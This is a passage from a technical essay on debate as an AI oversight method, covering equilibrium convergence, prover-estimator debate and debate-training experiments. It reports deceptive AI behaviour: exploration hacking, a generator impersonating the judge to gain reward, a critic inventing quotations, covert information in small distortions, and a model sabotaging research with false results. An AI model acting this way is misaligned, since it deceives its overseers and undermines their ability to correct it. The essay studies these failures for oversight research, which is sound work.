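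The revision scheme also stops as soon as the program no longer loses to the mixture, so the program it returns is a good response but may not be a best response. Nobody knows how far it falls short, and the guarantee for small additive errors holds only if that shortfall is bounded.

To keep the prompt short, some versions departed from the theory by giving the model only the five opponents with the most weight. If the omitted opponents have a total weight of w and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a best response to the others falls short of the true best response by at most w. When the prompt omitted all the opponents, the largest loss in rock-paper-scissors rose from 67 to 614, so the model was responding to the query and not just playing a strong general strategy.

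The model may still have drawn on strategies in its training data, as the paper acknowledges, because people have written about both games for decades. That makes p high. The model did more than copy, since each new program answered a specific mixture, but the experiments don't include a game whose good strategies are missing from the training data.

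## What do these results imply for debate and similar oversight protocols?

Theorems about debate describe what the debaters do at equilibrium, but they don't show that training reaches that equilibrium. The oracle results make this gap harder to dismiss, because even with perfect best responses, reaching an equilibrium can take exponentially long. The gap is more serious under some debate rules than others, and a protocol from October 2026 closes part of it by specifying one debater's strategy in advance.

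*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through self-play in a zero-sum game. Two debaters take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. If each debater writes a single 1,000-bit message about one fixed question, the debate is the game of texts. In a longer debate, an action is a complete plan for answering every question and replying to everything the opponent might write, so there are far more than 2^1000 actions.

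*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a circuit with S logic gates computes the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ S + 3 queries, or about 33 for a billion gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate where the output is wrong. The bound covers only what the judge has to check once both debaters play well, not the training needed to get them to that point.

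### The first claim of the safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
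2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Theorems about debate support only the second claim. The UK AI Security Institute, where Buhl and colleagues work, acknowledges in its alignment agenda that the first needs separate justification. Buhl and colleagues expect that, in general, enough training will bring the models close to equilibrium because it rewards good play. The hill game shows this isn't always true, since finding its equilibrium can take about √N steps even with perfect best responses.

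The obstacle Buhl and colleagues discuss most is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a certain strong counterargument. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of the Institute says that establishing convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking. In the worst case, convergence requires more than that, because the oracle in the hill game never passes up any reward.

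One of their proposed tests is to freeze one debater, train the other further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. Timbers and colleagues measured exploitability the same way, and in both cases failing to find a better response doesn't prove that none exists. Another test is to draw many samples from a trusted model, which helps only if that model has a reasonable chance of producing the missing argument.

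### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues had in mind the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime when it isn't. Fast tests can show that the number has factors without finding them. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both sides know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number.

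In the new protocol, a debater called Alice (the prover) makes an argument, and a debater called Bob (the estimator) only has to say how likely its parts are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches.
2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
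3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination, and a fixed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim.
4. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice declared, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Alice then picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim from step 2.
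5. After d levels, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Alice gains only what Bob loses. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another level of the same kind by only 0.01. Alice therefore earns very little from an obfuscated argument.

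The same defence would defeat honest arguments that depend on every subclaim, since Bob can cast a little doubt on each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, random errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the verdict with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to change the verdict, and ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 did, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

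This definition dates from a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in the main theorem. It uses each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the earlier definition used each subclaim's probability given the others.

Two bounds on Alice's average payoff make up the theorem. If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy that Alice uses, honest or not, some strategy for Bob keeps Alice's average payoff at or below

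(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The error η can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that at any such equilibrium, Alice is wrong on fewer than a fraction 5ε of questions. This requires each player to be within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best possible payoff, among other conditions.

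With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, this condition guarantees an error rate below 5% but requires both players to be within 0.00004 of optimal, on a scale from −1 to 1. An exploitability of 0.1, the target in most of the earlier examples, would be far too high to meet it.

### An estimator that exists but can't be built

The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses low regret. We fix Alice's strategy and start with a Bob who considers every combination of truth values equally likely. We then look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, whose average result under Bob's estimates differs by at least δ from its average under the true answers. If there is one, we shift Bob's probabilities slightly to reduce the difference, and look again.

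This is online gradient descent, a standard low-regret algorithm. The truth would pass every test, so the regret bound limits the number of corrections to 9 × 2^q/δ², or about 92 million for ten subclaims and δ = 0.01. Once no test can tell Bob's estimates from the truth, Alice can't exploit their errors.

The finished Bob is a circuit of limited size, but each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims, which in general take exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their algorithm "cannot be run". The algorithm shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find one by other means.

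Even the size of the finished Bob is a concern. The bound on his size grows as 2^(3q)/η², and since η must be about ε/ρ^(d+1), it grows with depth as ρ^(2d). Checking the whole tree means checking q^d subclaims, so by this bound Bob saves work in deep debates only if ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, q must be at least 17 subclaims per level, which makes the factor 2^(3q) about 2 × 10^15. The true requirement may be much lower, and the Institute lists tightening this bound as an open problem.

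The UK AI Security Institute also thinks the exponential-time algorithm is probably necessary. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* includes the problem of proving this or finding a counterexample, and of looking for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time version. The problem still appears to be open. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves limits on debates with an efficient honest opponent, which is a different question from how long it takes to construct such an opponent.

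Hazan and Koren's lower bound doesn't settle the Institute's question either, because the bound counts each call to a best-response oracle as one step, and the Institute is asking how much computation such a call requires. Given Alice's strategy, an exact oracle for Bob would return a suitable estimator in a single call, since a best response does at least as well as the Bob in the proof. Hazan and Koren show that finding an equilibrium can take exponentially long even with such an oracle. A training run could have trouble computing best responses, finding an equilibrium, or both.

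### A protocol with an explicit opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that handles the same class of stable problems without an estimator. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If the argument is less stable than the rules allow, Bob can point this out and win. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. After d levels, a human judges the remaining claim.

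Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, which is set by a linear program. The program minimizes the sum of the weights while requiring any set of errors that would change the verdict to have a total weight of at least 1. The minimum sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. If Alice's claim is false, the errors in the argument have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

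For example, suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most of the 99 don't. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so picking one of the 66 at random finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. Over three levels with ρ = 4, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 300 times raises this to 99%, whereas the full tree has 99³, or about 970,000, final subclaims.

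Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy, because an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob catches false answers with at least this probability whatever Alice does. A dominant strategy can still be hard to find through best responses. Against a Bob who always checks the first subclaim, a false answer with errors only in other subclaims wins every time, just as an honest one does, so an exact oracle may return the false answer.

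Fixing Bob's strategy in advance removes the tie and the need to search for an equilibrium between two learners. Every false answer then has a real chance of losing, so Alice's best response is to answer correctly, as long as Alice can find a stable argument.

It also makes the result easy to check. Suppose Alice has to win all 300 repetitions, and does so on 98% of questions. By Li and colleagues' theorem, a false answer survives less than 1% of the time whatever strategy Alice uses, so at most about 2% of Alice's answers are false, however Alice was trained. In prover-estimator debate, a high payoff for Alice may only mean that Bob is badly trained.

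| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | estimate how likely the subclaims are | reject fragile arguments, or draw a subclaim |
| Bob's strategy | exists, but the proof gives no practical way to build it | explicit |
| Honest play is | a Stackelberg equilibrium | a dominant strategy |
| The guarantee covers | the average over questions | every question |

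The protocol shows that a different set of rules can avoid the exponential-time construction, but it doesn't settle the Institute's question, which is about estimators. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only query human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, so theirs is close to the best possible. The bound is on human judgements, not best-response calls, and it means that arguments in which every step matters still take many human judgements to check.

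The guarantee still assumes that the human is right about the final subclaim and that everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with dominant strategies than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, but report no experiments.

### What each kind of oracle would guarantee

For debates where both sides need training, the guarantee depends on what training can achieve. If both debaters write freely and training finds exact best responses, the general upper bound is about √N steps, which is too large to be useful unless the messages are very short. Only experiments can show whether debates about real questions contain anything like the hill game, and which of several equally good arguments training tends to find.

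With a smooth oracle, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the length of a message. But the upper bound for reaching the accuracy that prover-estimator debate needs, 0.00004, is about 3.6 trillion rounds, even if 1,000 bits were enough to describe a debater's entire strategy. If training instead behaves like Hedge with a prior, and the best strategy has a reference probability of one in a million, the upper bound is still about 72 billion rounds. Training may need far fewer rounds than these bounds. How closely a training run resembles either oracle is an empirical question.

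If one side has few options, exact best responses from the other side are enough to find an approximate equilibrium. For example, if Bob can only choose which of 99 subclaims to check, he can run Hedge over the 99 choices, and 230 best-response calls for Alice bring the exploitability down to 0.1. A developer could apply this more widely by giving the critic a fixed list of objections. But the result would be an equilibrium of the restricted game, so someone would still have to show that the list contains an objection to every false argument that matters.

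When a model never produces a certain class of arguments, training can at best find an equilibrium of the game without those arguments. Prover-estimator debate protects against flaws that neither debater can locate, because Bob can still win by being suitably uncertain. That protection fails if Bob never learned to be uncertain or strategically withholds his doubts. One question in the UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is how the debate game changes if a model knows that it is in training and tries to avoid modification.

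In many experiments a single model plays both sides. The link between regret and exploitability still holds, but every update that improves Alice also changes Bob, and no theorem here shows that shared training keeps regret low in both roles. If the model never finds an argument while playing Alice, it may also be unable to answer that argument while playing Bob. Prover-estimator debate fits this setup poorly, because Bob has more computation than Alice in its theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Bob stays close to a best response to Alice's current strategy.

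### A test of noise in prompted debates

Chen and colleagues tested whether randomness helps in debate, using 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either voted or asked for another round.

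In the control condition, all three always chose the most likely next token. Chen and colleagues then tested two sources of randomness: noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the probabilities that each debater saw, and sampling of the debaters' text at a temperature of 0.8. Each alone raised the share of correct verdicts a little. Using both raised it most, and was the only significant improvement over the control (p = 0.045, one-tailed).

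The statistical evidence is weak. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, and the experiment compared three noisy conditions with the control. Part of the improvement came from the judge abstaining less often (p = 0.035).

The experiment also doesn't test convergence. The models weren't trained, so their strategies didn't change from one debate to the next, and Chen and colleagues measured neither regret nor exploitability. In the theory, a smooth oracle applies noise to every possible argument before choosing one, but in the experiment each debater saw a single noisy score for arguments it had already made. Verdicts could become more accurate because the arguments are more varied, even if the debaters are no closer to equilibrium.

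### Training by debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters. The generator, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic, Bob, argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of eight judge votes in Alice's favour, and Bob's reward is the remaining share. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, and about half of each batch trains each role.

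Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

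Kenton and colleagues played Alice and Bob from slightly earlier and later checkpoints against each other to see whether the two roles were still improving. Both improved early on, but after about 40% of training the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This is encouraging evidence about self-play dynamics, but it doesn't show that the debaters reached an equilibrium. Training also settles when a better argument exists but the model never produces it, and comparing the model with its own recent versions can't reveal such an argument. Training a new critic from scratch against a frozen generator would be a stronger test.

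The result also depended on limiting the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even with these limits, Bob isn't a small player, since 150 words is about 7,000 bits. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

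When a further experiment weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Adding a rebuttal by Alice recovered most of the lost accuracy. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the winning strategies exploit them, so reaching an equilibrium would not make the debaters honest. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the final judgement is correct.

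Other results from 2026 are mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues simulated training by picking the best of several samples. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic further through self-play added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

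The choice of judge may matter as much as the training method. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge mathematics without examples. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help a human judge.

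### How much should the worst case count?

The worst-case bounds may not tell us much about natural arguments. The hill game has a single peak, whereas a good argument can usually be worded in many ways, and a weaker version often earns partial credit. Double oracle methods have found strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds in very large games, and Kenton and colleagues' debaters settled down without any guarantee that they would. Debate designers can also avoid rules that make the search hard.

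The bounds may matter in practice because a dishonest debater chooses the argument, and so has some control over which problem the opponent faces. Obfuscated arguments are an example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these arguments emerged in earlier experiments without anyone setting out to construct them. The Institute adds that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, while a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they fall. With a 1% error rate, such a model could give false answers on the 100 most important of 10,000 research tasks.

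The lower bound also relies on an oracle that picks unhelpfully among equally good answers, and a debater with aims of its own could do something similar. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the judge penalises only errors above a certain size. Smaller distortions don't change who wins, but they can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and the total amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. One of the Institute's research problems, which it calls unexploitable search, is how to make a model choose at random among equally good solutions. That kind of random choice made the search fast in the hill game.

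The experiments are better evidence of whether debate training will work on ordinary questions than the lower bound, which doesn't show that natural debates are hard. A safety case has to meet a higher standard. If it relies on training having reached an equilibrium, it needs a reason why this game is not like the hill game, and the amount of training isn't such a reason. Li and colleagues' protocol provides a better one for stable arguments, because Bob's strategy is known and Alice's win rate limits how often she can be wrong.
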